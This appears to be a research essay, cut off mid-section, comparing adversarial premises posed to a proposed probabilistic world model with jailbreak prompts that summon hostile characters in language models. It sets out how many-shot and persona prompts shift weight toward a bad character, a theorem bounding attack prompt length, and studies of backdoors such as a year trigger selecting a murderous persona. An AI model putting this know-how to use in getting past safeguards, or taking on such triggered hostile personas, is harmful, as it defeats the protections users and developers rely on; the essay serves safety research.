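# Adversarial queries to a probabilistic world model, compared with jailbreak prompts that summon characters

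## What a world model is asked, and why jailbreak prompts are a useful comparison

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text by predicting how a given text would continue. Developers usually train it further to speak as a helpful assistant, but users can often get it to drop that role. A prompt that assigns the model another role, or describes another speaker in enough detail, tends to produce text in that speaker's voice. People call a prompt a jailbreak if it gets past the assistant's refusals, by this or any other method.

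A probabilistic world model is a different kind of system, and so far mostly a proposed one. It holds many hypotheses about how the world works, weights each one, and answers a question with a probability averaged over all of them. Since the world contains people, some of the hypotheses contain agents, meaning entities that pursue goals. This raises the question of whether someone who chooses the query, or the evidence attached to it, can bring out one of those agents the way a jailbreak prompt brings out a character.

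When a user tells a language model that it is an old smuggler in a story and asks how the night's work went, the model answers as the smuggler. A world model might have records of a shop where the till came up short on two Fridays. A user adds the premise that the camera footage for both evenings is missing, and asks how probable it is that the till will be short again next Friday. Neither the premise nor the question mentions an agent, but the missing footage is best explained by somebody stealing, so a world model that reasons well will give a higher probability than it would without the premise.

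A jailbreak prompt that summons a smuggler produces text in the smuggler's voice, whereas a world model queried about a situation involving a thief returns only a probability. This is a large difference, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the probability depends on which explanation the premise favours, and some explanations include an agent with an interest in what that probability is.

### The Scientist AI in outline

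A detailed proposal for such a system is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described a world model that generates causal theories to explain observations and an inference machine that answers questions from those theories. They worried that AI agents trained to imitate people or collect reward may pick up goals nobody chose, and thought that a system that only estimates probabilities should have much less room for goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the proposal into definitions and theorems in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

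The 2026 version uses only statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", which excludes expressions like "Hello!". A query is a pair (x, y), where x is the premise and y is the question. Each is a statement or a combination of statements built with "and" and "not". A trained network called the Predictor, written Q, takes the query and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability of y given x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which the input is a claim about rain in Montreal and the output is 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but they are probabilities of the next word, so it can assign a high probability to a false sentence.

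For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on the query. For the till, it might propose that a cashier is taking money, that the note counter is faulty, or that the cameras wipe their footage after a week. Q, not the Explainer, estimates how probable each statement is, and the system averages over several sets of statements. In their overview *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (March 2026) say that this component, which they call the generator, may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments. They accept this because a neutral estimator judges the arguments afterwards. That seems mostly right, but an explanation the Explainer never proposes can enter the answer only through the network's own quick estimate.

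A deployment layer of ordinary code surrounds all this and can withhold the number when a guardrail predicts that releasing it would raise the chance of harm too much.

Q is also stateless, so each answer depends on the current query alone. A user trying to trick it can't build up to the trick over a long conversation, as people sometimes do with chatbots, and has to put everything into x. But x can hold a lot, because Bengio and colleagues expect questions to be short and allow premises that join many clauses.

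### How a premise changes the answer

Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, its weight before any data come in. The Scientist AI's prior gives shorter hypotheses more weight, halving the weight for every extra bit needed to describe the hypothesis. The likelihood is the probability of the actual data if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling so that the weights sum to one, gives the posterior.

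Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the till, and the theft hypothesis takes three more bits to describe, so it starts with an eighth of the other's weight. These figures and the ones that follow are invented.

| | Faulty note counter | Thieving cashier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Likelihood of the two recorded shortfalls | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Posterior | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the footage is missing | 0.02 | 0.32 |
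| Weight once the premise is added | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a shortfall next Friday | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Without the premise that footage is missing, the probability of another shortfall is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Missing footage is sixteen times as probable with a thief as with a faulty counter. This is four bits of evidence, since each bit doubles the odds, so the odds of theft rise from 1:4 to 4:1. The probability of another shortfall becomes 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50. The premise changes the weights of the two hypotheses but not the probability of a shortfall under each.

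In general, with W running over the hypotheses and P_n standing for the ideal probabilities after n records of training data:

P_n(y | x) = Σ_W P_n(W | x) × P_n(y | x, W)

The sum assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true. In the 2026 formal version, several causal models can be true at once, because two different programs may describe the same world, but the idea of averaging still applies.

Bengio and colleagues define P_n(y | x) as P_0(y | x, D_n), where P_0 is the prior and D_n is the dataset. The model therefore conditions on the user's premise x in the same way as on the training records, so the weight it gives each W, P_n(W | x), depends on the premise as well as the data. A prompt has a similar effect on a language model, if we think of the model's predictions as a mixture over possible speakers that the prompt reweights.

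### Which hypotheses would be a problem

A thief at a till does not endanger the world model that represents him. Most hypotheses that contain agents are similarly harmless and often true, and a world model without them would make poor predictions about shops, elections and wars. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about much nastier agents, writing that the posterior "may contain latent models of malicious agents without being one".

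The worrying kind is a hidden-agent hypothesis, called A from here on, in which the agent shapes the data or the predicted answers to serve its own goals. Suppose the shop's manager typed in the two shortfalls himself because he wants the cashier dismissed. If someone asks whether the cashier steals, taking A seriously lowers the probability, as it should. But if someone asks what the till record will show next Friday, the best prediction under A is whatever suits the manager, because he controls the record. That is good forecasting if A is true, but a problem if A is false and a premise has given it weight anyway.

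How much trouble depends on the weight. Write a for P_n(A | x). The averaging formula becomes

P_n(y | x) = a × P_n(y | x, A) + (1 − a) × P_n(y | x, not A)

and it follows that the answer differs from the one without A by at most a. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million can hardly move an answer, however cunning the agent in it. (A shift of one in a million does matter if the question concerns a disaster with a probability of one in a billion.) An attacker who wants to exploit A therefore needs a premise that raises a.

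Hypotheses also differ in scope. The scheming manager belongs to a scenario-level hypothesis, which is about the case the query describes, while a world-level hypothesis is about how the world works in general. One world-level hypothesis with a hidden agent is that whoever supplied much of the training data kept it accurate up to some date so that people would trust forecasts about later events.

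The 2026 formalism can represent both kinds. Its causal models assign a mechanism to every variable, which makes them world-level, while "the cashier is stealing" is a statement that a model can leave open. A single causal model in which cashiers sometimes steal and note counters sometimes fail allows both explanations of the till, so strictly speaking, the table above averages over scenarios. The arithmetic is the same, but the weights rest on very different amounts of evidence. A premise about one shop is weighed against the handful of records about that shop. A world-level hypothesis has had to account for all n records, so one more clause from a user is small by comparison. However, records that two hypotheses predict equally well do not help separate them, and a hypothesis with a hidden agent clever enough to keep the data accurate would predict the records as well as one without it.

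If a premise did give more weight to a world-level hidden agent, the effect would reach every question asked under that premise, whatever the subject. The effect would end with the query, because Q is stateless and the next user starts again from the weights that the dataset alone supports.

Bengio and colleagues give two replies to the worry that a malicious agent might come to dominate the posterior. They argue that people could detect the agent by asking the system for its explanations of the data. They also argue that a posterior that gives substantial weight to such an agent gives a high probability to the harm it would do, which pushes the guardrail toward withholding answers. Both replies concern the posterior weight an agent gains through training. If a user's premise raises that weight instead, the second reply keeps some force, because the guardrail can use the same premise and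 would probably withhold the answer. That holds only if the agent's plan leads to the kind of harm that the designers specified.

### What the designers claim, and what anyone has tested

Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from the scope of their 2026 formal results, along with prompt injection (planting text in a system's input so that it works as an instruction) and deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

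They address hostile input in one paragraph near the end, where they write that the architecture gives "structural reasons to expect partial robustness" to adversarial queries, prompt injection and data poisoning. The system attributes untrusted text to a source, so it treats a planted order to ignore earlier instructions as a report that somebody wrote those words. Likewise, it treats a false claim slipped into the training data as evidence that somebody made the claim. They add that this does not rule out attacks on the attribution step itself. LawZero goes further and expects that the well-known jailbreak tricks "are likely to lose their grip here", but concedes that the situation needs more study.

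Attribution seems to be a good defense against text that works as an order, but the premise about the camera footage is a factual statement that the user asks the system to suppose. The more closely Q approximates the posterior, the more fully its answer will reflect that premise. Injection and poisoning each get an argument, but adversarial queries, the other threat in that sentence, do not.

Approximation creates a separate problem. The accuracy argument concerns the queries that users are likely to send, but Bengio and colleagues note that any Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare queries, which an attacker would look for. In the earlier paper, from 2025, they suggested two possible run-time defences but tested neither. The system could detect the conditions that an attack exploits and reject the query, or it could use extra computation on new explanations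 until the weakness is fixed.

Another option is to restrict what users may ask. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two rules might be enough for a public version. Users could pose queries only in the form reserved for known facts, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. The query about the till seems to follow both rules, since it consists of factual statements about a camera and some cash. The thief comes in only when the system infers an explanation.

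No complete Scientist AI seems to exist yet. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and they give a list of requirements for the attribution step, not a finished algorithm. In 2025, methods for learning a posterior over theories had worked only on small, specialised theories, and Bengio and colleagues said that scaling them up remained to be shown. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was underway, one component at a time. When LawZero published *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, its press release for the formal paper, on July 2, 2026, the experiments on the paper's assumptions were still proposals. So there is no published sign that anyone has tested such a system with adversarial queries, although unpublished or more recent tests may well exist.

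The first systems available for testing may also be hybrids. The short-term plan in 2025 was to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. The full Predictor is supposed to be trained from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments on one made from a pretrained language model could provide evidence for the approach. Such a system would have learned to continue human text before it learned to estimate probabilities, so a prompt written to summon a character might actually do so.

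## Prompts as evidence about which character is speaking

A language model learns from texts by many kinds of writers. Inferring who is writing helps predict the next words, because a physicist and a conspiracy theorist will finish the same sentence differently, and the model's only evidence about the writer is the text so far. This is the reasoning behind treating the model as a mixture of characters whose weights the prompt shifts.

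Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reached this idea by comparing a language model's dialogue to role-play, which let them discuss a character's beliefs and goals without attributing either to the underlying system. They thought the model was more like an improvising performer than a scripted actor, who has studied one part in advance. Drawing on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous author janus, they described the model as a simulator that can generate endlessly many characters. As a conversation proceeds, the model maintains a "superposition of simulacra", meaning a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far. If a user asks the smuggler from the previous section about his night's work, the model could continue with a kind smuggler or a violent one. Once a line of text has him threatening a customs officer,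 the kind smugglers lose most of their probability.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is probably the fullest recent statement of the idea. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, claim no originality for their version because the idea is now common.

### Seven lines from a hostile character

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. For a character H,

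odds of H after the prompt = odds of H before × P(prompt | H) / P(prompt | not H)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the prompt if H is writing divided by its probability if somebody else is. This is the calculation from the till example, applied to possible writers instead of possible explanations.

For illustration, suppose a hostile character starts with a weight of 0.001, or odds of 1:999, and each line of the prompt is three times as likely to come from that character as from anyone else. After k lines, the character's odds are 3^k / 999.

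| Lines | Odds of the hostile character | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 59 | 0.98 |

The hostile character's low starting weight puts it about ten bits short of even odds, and each line supplies about 1.6 bits, so its weight passes one half at the seventh line. After the third line its weight is still below 3%, and someone who stopped there could easily conclude that prompts of this kind are harmless.

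The factor of three has to hold for each line given the lines before it. Pasting in the same line seven times probably wouldn't work, because after a few repetitions almost any writer is likely to keep repeating it, and the ratio falls towards one. If the hostile character is less likely than other people to write a line, that line reduces the character's weight.

### Whether trained networks make this inference

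Much of the support for the formula comes from research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without further training. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, puts the highest probability on "Polish", though nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from examples.

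Their explanation is that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that determines which text is likely to come next. A model has to infer this concept to predict the document well, and it can also infer a concept from the examples in a prompt. Its prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by their probability given the prompt. This has the same form as a world model's average over hypotheses.

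Xie and colleagues proved a theorem about models trained on documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a word at each step. With enough examples in the prompt, the trained model's top guess becomes the best possible one for the concept behind the prompt. This holds if the concept is in the training data and each example adds more information about it than the unnatural joins between examples take away. For example, an ordinary biography wouldn't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

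The theorem assumes a model that fits its training data perfectly, so Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Extra examples didn't help when the training text had only one concept, and prompts built from five concepts absent from training also failed. If characters behave like these concepts, a prompt can only select among characters the model learned in training, although Xie and colleagues suggest that a large model might recombine parts it has learned separately.

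Some evidence suggests the inference isn't exactly Bayesian. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the same four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orderings. The product of four ratios is the same in any order, so the plain formula can't explain this variation, though the joins between examples might explain part of it. *AutoElicit* (2024) also cites work that found language models violate the martingale property on data whose order carries no information, and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. The property means that a reasoner can't expect its estimate to drift in a known direction as more data arrive. A Bayesian reasoner satisfies it because it would already have adjusted for any drift it expected. However, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes experiments in which transformers (the type of network behind most language models) closely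 mimicked a Bayesian predictor. It seems reasonable to use the formula for the direction and rough size of a shift, but not for exact weights.

### What each kind of prompt supplies

In a role-play prompt, the user states who is speaking, and one such sentence can be as strong evidence as many lines of text. If an introduction is a thousand times as likely to come before the hostile character's text as before anyone else's, it alone raises that character's weight from 0.001 to about one half. The strength of this evidence should depend on how often such introductions turn out to be true. In a novel, a man the narrator introduces as a smuggler nearly always goes on to talk like one. In a chat log, users make the same requests of assistants who play along and assistants who decline, so the request alone is presumably weak evidence about which kind will answer.

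Role prompts can select more than a personality. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) describes a simulacrum as including a writing style, a way of thinking and even the language of the reply. It treats the prompt as a way to make the model favour simulacra that suit the task.

A persona description lists some traits, and the model infers the rest. *A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines latent personas as "collections of correlated propensities", bundles of traits that go together in the training text. So the description needn't mention the behaviour the user wants. A man who despises the law, trusts nobody and owes money to dangerous people is more likely than most to help with a burglary, and a model that has learned this correlation will give more probability to his helping when a prompt lists those traits.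 The correlation also limits how much a long description can add, because a trait that the earlier ones already imply has a likelihood ratio close to one.

In a many-shot prompt, the user writes out a long series of exchanges in which the assistant complies with requests it would normally refuse, and then adds a real request. The prompt doesn't state who is speaking, but each exchange is a sample of how the answering character behaves, almost exactly as in the seven-line example. *The Persona Selection Model* describes these prompts as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests". An attacker who can write the opening words of the model's answer gets a similar effect from very little text, since a character who has begun by agreeing will most likely carry on. The next section covers measurements of how steadily the many-shot effect grows with the number of examples.

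### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the mixture account into a theorem about jailbreaks. They assume a scoring function for some behaviour, such as politeness, that gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). They then write the model as a mixture of two components,

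P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

where α is the weight of the badly behaved component before any prompt.

The theorem needs two conditions. The bad component has to behave badly whatever the prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The components also have to stay distinguishable however long the text gets, which means that when the text is drawn from P_bad, each new sentence raises the natural log of the likelihood ratio of P_bad to P_good by more than β on average. In the seven-line example, β is log 3, or about 1.1.

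Under these conditions, for any margin ε, however small, some prompt pushes the model's average score below γ + ε. A length of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough. With α = 0.001, β = log 3 and ε = 0.1, this comes to ten lines. That is three more than it takes to pass one half, because the theorem asks for a nearly complete takeover. It is also an upper bound, so shorter prompts may exist.

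The proof is fairly short. Let P_bad write k sentences. By the second condition, the log of the likelihood ratio for the whole text averages more than βk. At least one text must do as well as the average, so there is a text that P_bad is more than e^(βk) times as likely to write as P_good. Used as a prompt, this text moves nearly all the weight to P_bad by Bayes' rule. The weight that stays with P_good can shift the average score by at most

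2 × (1 − α)/α × e^(−βk)

and this falls below ε once k reaches the length above. The prompt doesn't need to contain an instruction or a trick. It only has to be the sort of text that the bad component writes and the good one doesn't.

The theorem relies on sampling from the real P_bad, which an attacker doesn't have, so Wolf and colleagues tested a substitute. They fine-tuned a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat to show the negative side of a behaviour such as agreeableness, then prompted the original model with text from the copy. The original's predictions moved towards the copy's. A curve fitted to the first few sentences put the crossover at about three sentences, close to where the original's behaviour actually changed. A rough stand-in for the bad component therefore seems to be good enough, at least for the behaviours they tried.

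### Why a small weight is not a safe one

Companies train assistants to behave well, which in the mixture account lowers α, the hostile character's prior weight. This helps in ordinary use, where a character with a thousandth of its former weight appears about a thousandth as often. But the length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If training cuts the prior weight from one in a thousand to one in a million, the character's weight given the prompt passes one half at the thirteenth line instead of the seventh, so the attacker has to write six more lines.

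The character would be out of reach only if its weight were exactly zero. That is hard to achieve, and developers may not want it, because a model with no hostile characters would presumably write poor villains and be bad at predicting what a blackmailer will do.

Other defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. Developers often place fixed instructions before the user's text, and these count as evidence for the good component. Wolf and colleagues show, under some extra conditions, that the attacker can outweigh the instructions with a prompt that grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's refusals have the same effect as the instructions, so an attacker who starts too gently makes the attack harder. The developer can also generate n answers and release only the best-scoring one, which adds (log n)/β sentences. Choosing the best of a hundred answers would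 add about four lines in the seven-line example. A limit on prompt length would work in principle, as Wolf and colleagues point out, but it would have to be very strict if three sentences are enough for an attack.

The training may even help the attacker. When Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the model before its assistant training, β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, lowers α but raises β. This would make sense if the trained assistant almost never writes nasty sentences, because each one would then be stronger evidence that another character is writing. Suppose training cuts the hostile character's weight to one in a million but also multiplies β by five, so that each line is 243 times as likely to come from that character. Its weight then passes one half at the third line,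 sooner than before the training. Their measurements cover only two behaviours in one family of models, and they use fine-tuned copies in place of the true components.

### Whether the characters are separate

Splitting a model into two components assumes very little, because any distribution over texts can be written as a weighted sum of two others. Wolf and colleagues suggest thinking of the components as the different sources of the training data, some polite and some not. The stronger assumptions are about β and γ. If the bad component drifts towards good behaviour after a calming prompt, the condition on γ fails. If the two components grow more alike as the text gets longer, β shrinks towards zero. A version of the theorem still holds if β shrinks slowly enough, but the required prompt length may no longer be logarithmic in 1/α.

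Another doubt is that characters may not be separate things, but combinations of traits that vary in strength. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a network that control character traits. Marks and colleagues report that researchers found such patterns for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and that prompts, examples and training all affect the same patterns.

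Characters that vary continuously are not much of a problem for the account. In one version of their result, Xie and colleagues let concepts vary continuously. Neighbouring concepts are then too similar to distinguish from the prompt, but they also produce similar predictions, so confusing them makes little difference. It would be a bigger problem if the network blended characters. In a mixture, one character writes the whole text and the reader is unsure which, so repeated sampling should give some answers that are clearly hostile and others that are clearly not, whereas a blend would make every answer slightly hostile. In the Llama experiment, Wolf and colleagues saw two types of answer after the hostile prompts, one that showed the bad behaviour and one that tried to avoid it. This fits a mixture better, although it comes from one experiment and both behaviours tested had obvious opposites.

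### What assistant training leaves of the mixture

The theorem applies to a chatbot only if it is still a mixture in the sense the theorem requires. Marks and colleagues mostly think it is. On their view, the model learns a distribution over characters from its original training text, including many possible versions of an assistant, such as helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each later training dialogue is evidence about which version is right, so versions that would have given the trained answer gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so a user's text can shift it further.

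Proponents of the persona view rely heavily on some odd results about how training generalises. Researchers trained a model to insert security holes into code, and it began to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This largely went away if the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code during training. The persona view predicts this, since writing bad code on request is no evidence of malice. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century.

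One critic, in the LessWrong comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, objected that the persona view could have explained the opposite of most of these results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, and very few are malicious, so if the model had stayed friendly after training on such code, a supporter could have said that the persona view predicted it. The critic wanted predictions made in advance. Someone replied that the training examples look too egregious to be ordinary carelessness, but the critic disagreed because plenty of real programmers take the same shortcuts. The critic did grant that the bird names are harder to explain away.

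In the odds formula, the likelihood ratio seems to matter more than the base rate. Malicious programmers may be rare, but all the training examples are attributed to the same assistant. If each example is even slightly more likely to come from a malicious programmer than a careless one, the evidence adds up over enough of them, and the critic's point fails. The point holds if careless programmers are just as likely to write those examples, because then no number of them will shift the weight. The general complaint about prediction in advance seems fair to me either way, and testing it would require someone to estimate the ratio from the training text before running the experiment.

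Some observations don't fit a pure mixture of characters. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message that assigned a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the message, the pretrained version stayed close to even. The assistant's preferences affected text that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing, which we wouldn't expect from a plain text predictor. Other researchers have found a small number of internal features that exist only after assistant training. Marks and colleagues conclude that it is somewhat too strong to treat this training as only conditioning on evidence.

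Gibberish jailbreaks are another awkward case. An attacker with access to a model's internals can search automatically for strings that make it comply. These strings seem unlikely to be evidence of a compliant character, since nobody writes like that. Marks and colleagues think the strings exploit bugs in the network, and compare this to getting a story's author drunk so that a character behaves strangely. Such an attack doesn't depend on α or β, so the odds formula can't be used to predict how long the string must be.

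Something other than a character might also be choosing what to do. On the router view, training adds a simple mechanism that picks which character to play, perhaps whichever one keeps the user talking. Each answer would still sound like a character, but this mechanism, rather than the evidence in the prompt, would determine which one. Views range from one in which the network is a neutral simulator with no goals to one in which it has alien goals of its own and plays the assistant as a mask.

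Another commenter, drawing on the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, argued that heavy reinforcement learning gradually distorts the assistant until the character and the model are no longer distinct. Marks and colleagues agree that much larger training runs could make the persona view less useful. Their impression was that it had not become less useful during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew a great deal, but they give no measurements to support this.

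## Measurements of how context selects a character

In the seven-line example, the hostile character's weight stayed low for several lines and then climbed steeply. The numbers were invented, but the shape follows from the odds formula, so researchers can look for it in real models. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) did so in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, and also tried to predict how many examples a model needs before it switches.

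### The switch in Llama

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each set about one kind of person (a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist or someone who believes life has no meaning). Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. A prompt contained up to 128 of these questions, already answered as that person would answer them and laid out as a conversation with the assistant. They then asked a new question and recorded the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, gave to the answer that person would give. For each prompt length, they drew 100 random sets of examples.

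In each set, the in-character answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest. A model that only copied the most recent answer would be right about half the time, so such copying can't explain the result. With few examples, the model mostly answered against the persona. As examples were added, the probability of the in-character answer rose slowly at first, then quickly around one half, and levelled off near its maximum.

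To describe the curve, they took the logarithm of the odds formula, which turns the product of likelihood ratios into a sum:

log odds of the persona = b + g × N^(1 − d)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log of the odds before any example, g is the strength of the evidence, and d is a discount between 0 and 1. Every example adds the same amount when d is zero, as in the seven-line case, and later examples add less when d is larger. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount, which doesn't come from Bayes' rule, because earlier measurements of many-shot prompts had found diminishing returns.

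The discount strongly affects the length of the prompt. Suppose again that the first example is three times as likely to come from the hostile character as from anyone else, and take a discount of 0.5 for illustration.

| Starting weight of the character | Examples needed to pass one half, no discount | Examples needed, discount of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a thousand | 7 | 40 |
| One in a million | 13 | 159 |

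If training lowers the character's weight from one in a thousand to one in a million, an attacker needs 119 more examples with the discount, compared with six more lines without it, as in the previous section. The same training therefore gives more protection with the discount. Still, a character that is a thousand times as rare needs a prompt only four times as long.

The discount may be consistent with Bayesian inference. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies how models learn a graph's structure from context, uses almost the same formula and attributes the discount to correlated observations. A narcissist's tenth boast reveals less about him than his first, so a Bayesian would discount it too. The paper also proposes that b depends on a hypothesis's complexity, with complex hypotheses needing more evidence. A network that only matched recent patterns would not be expected to penalise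 complexity, so a penalty in the fitted values would be a sign of real inference. The Scientist AI has a similar penalty by design, since it prefers shorter hypotheses.

### Predicting where the switch comes

Bigelow and colleagues also changed the models from the inside, using a method called activation steering. They recorded a network's internal activity on answers that matched a persona and on answers that didn't, and took the average difference between the two. Adding some multiple m of this difference back into the network pushes it towards the persona, whatever the prompt contains. If the Bayesian account is right, steering should work like a change in the prior, adding a constant to the log odds:

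log odds of the persona = b + s × m + g × N^(1 − d)

where s measures how strongly steering acts. The switch comes at the value of N that makes this sum zero. A model steered towards narcissism should therefore switch after fewer examples, and a model steered away from it should need more.

They fitted the four numbers b, s, g and d to the model's behaviour at some steering strengths, then predicted its behaviour at strengths they had held out. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlation between predicted and measured switch points was 0.97. Near a switch point, a small change in either the number of examples or the steering strength moved the model from mostly one character to mostly the other.

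The results were similar in other models. For Gemma-2-9B both correlations were 0.97, while for Qwen-2.5-7B they were 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.91 for the switch points. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative of the first model, had a correlation of 0.98 for the probabilities and switched after a few examples, so size doesn't seem to make a model more resistant. For traits that assistants already show readily, such as an interest in science, the correlation dropped to 0.87.

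These correlations are high, but the predictions were fairly easy, because the held-out cases were other steering strengths for personas that Bigelow and colleagues had already measured. Predicting the switch for a new character would require measuring part of that character's curve first, or a way to estimate its starting odds. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than it describes single prompts, and an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Finally, the questions cover only what the model would say, and a model that agrees with a psychopath's opinions in a questionnaire may or may not act on them when given a task.

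Steering has a linear effect only within a limited range of strengths. At large strengths, the probability fell back to one half regardless of how many examples the prompt contained, which suggests that the network had stopped working properly. In a few other models, steering had no clear effect.

In an extra experiment without a persona, they showed the model sentences from financial news with the positive, neutral and negative labels swapped. The model adopted the swapped labels, following the same kind of curve (a correlation of 0.96), though it needed many more examples. Selecting a character is therefore probably one case of something more general, in which context selects among the patterns the model has learned, including arbitrary rules. This makes the comparison with a world model easier, because a world model chooses among hypotheses that are mostly not about speakers.

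### What assistant training does to the curve

If training only lowers a character's starting weight, then enough examples will bring the character back. If training makes the model forget how the character behaves, they won't. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, built a formula that separates the two. It treats the model as a mixture of the behaviour in the examples and everything else:

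probability of the next example = (ρ₁ × P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ × P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁ × P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ × P₂^(Kn))

The behaviour has prior weight ρ₁ and gives each example probability P₁, while ρ₂ and P₂ are the same quantities for the rest of the mixture. K is how strongly each of the n examples counts. Lowering ρ₁ moves the curve to the right. Lowering P₁ reduces the curve's final height, so even a very long prompt can't fully restore the behaviour.

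Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small networks that they trained on artificial text from five hidden sources, in the style of Xie and colleagues. They compared it with three formulas that don't come from Bayes' rule. All four fit the whole curve about equally well. When they fitted the formulas to only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the smallest error, 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best. The advantage is modest, but extrapolation is the harder test, and a developer would want to extrapolate before deciding how long a prompt to allow.

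They then trained the networks further on text from only one of the five sources. A little of this training changed the prior weights a great deal but left the networks' knowledge of the other four sources mostly unchanged. Larger networks needed more training before their priors moved. In Llama 3.1 8B, assistant training lowered the prior weight of harmful behaviour but didn't make the behaviour harder to bring out with examples. This fits the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, in which a lower prior only lengthens the prompt. Wolf and colleagues' measurements suggested that assistant training increases the effect of each hostile sentence, and this result doesn't rule that out.

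Many-shot jailbreaks use this curve, and persona jailbreaks aim for the same shift with a description instead of examples. It is less clear how well the newest assistants resist either, because the curves were measured on open models, mostly released in 2024, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Some of the resistance in commercial products also comes from separate filters, which can stop a long prompt regardless of how the model would respond.

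### Harmless facts that add up to one person

In the experiments so far, every example displayed the persona's outlook fairly openly. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, tried facts that look harmless one at a time. They put together 90 details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, none of which is enough to identify him. After training on these details, a language model took on Hitler's identity and gave harmful answers on subjects that the details never touched. (The model with the archaic bird names, from the previous section, comes from the same paper.)

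The experiment fine-tuned the network on the 90 details, which changed its weights, and then tested it with ordinary questions. We can't assume that a prompt containing the same details would have the same effect, and the theory doesn't show that it would. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a trained network can make nearly Bayesian predictions even if its training process isn't Bayesian updating over the weights.

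Simple arithmetic does make the result less surprising, though. If each detail fits half of all people and the details are independent, 33 of them are enough to single out one person among eight billion. Identifying a famous man takes fewer, because training text mentions him far more often than it mentions most people. A reviewer who checks each detail separately for harm would approve all of them, because only the combination is harmful.

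Another experiment in the paper comes closer to prompting. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent aims of the Terminator in the second film of the series. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous aims of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year. The switch required the special training, but one ordinary fact in the context selected the hostile character.

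### Tests that language models fail

The main evidence against the Bayesian account uses the martingale property, introduced in the previous section. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate it with a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. Suppose a language model generates the other 50 results one after another. Its prediction for patient 100 should on average equal its prediction for patient 51, because the generated results add no information. If the average changes, the model has treated its own guesses as data.

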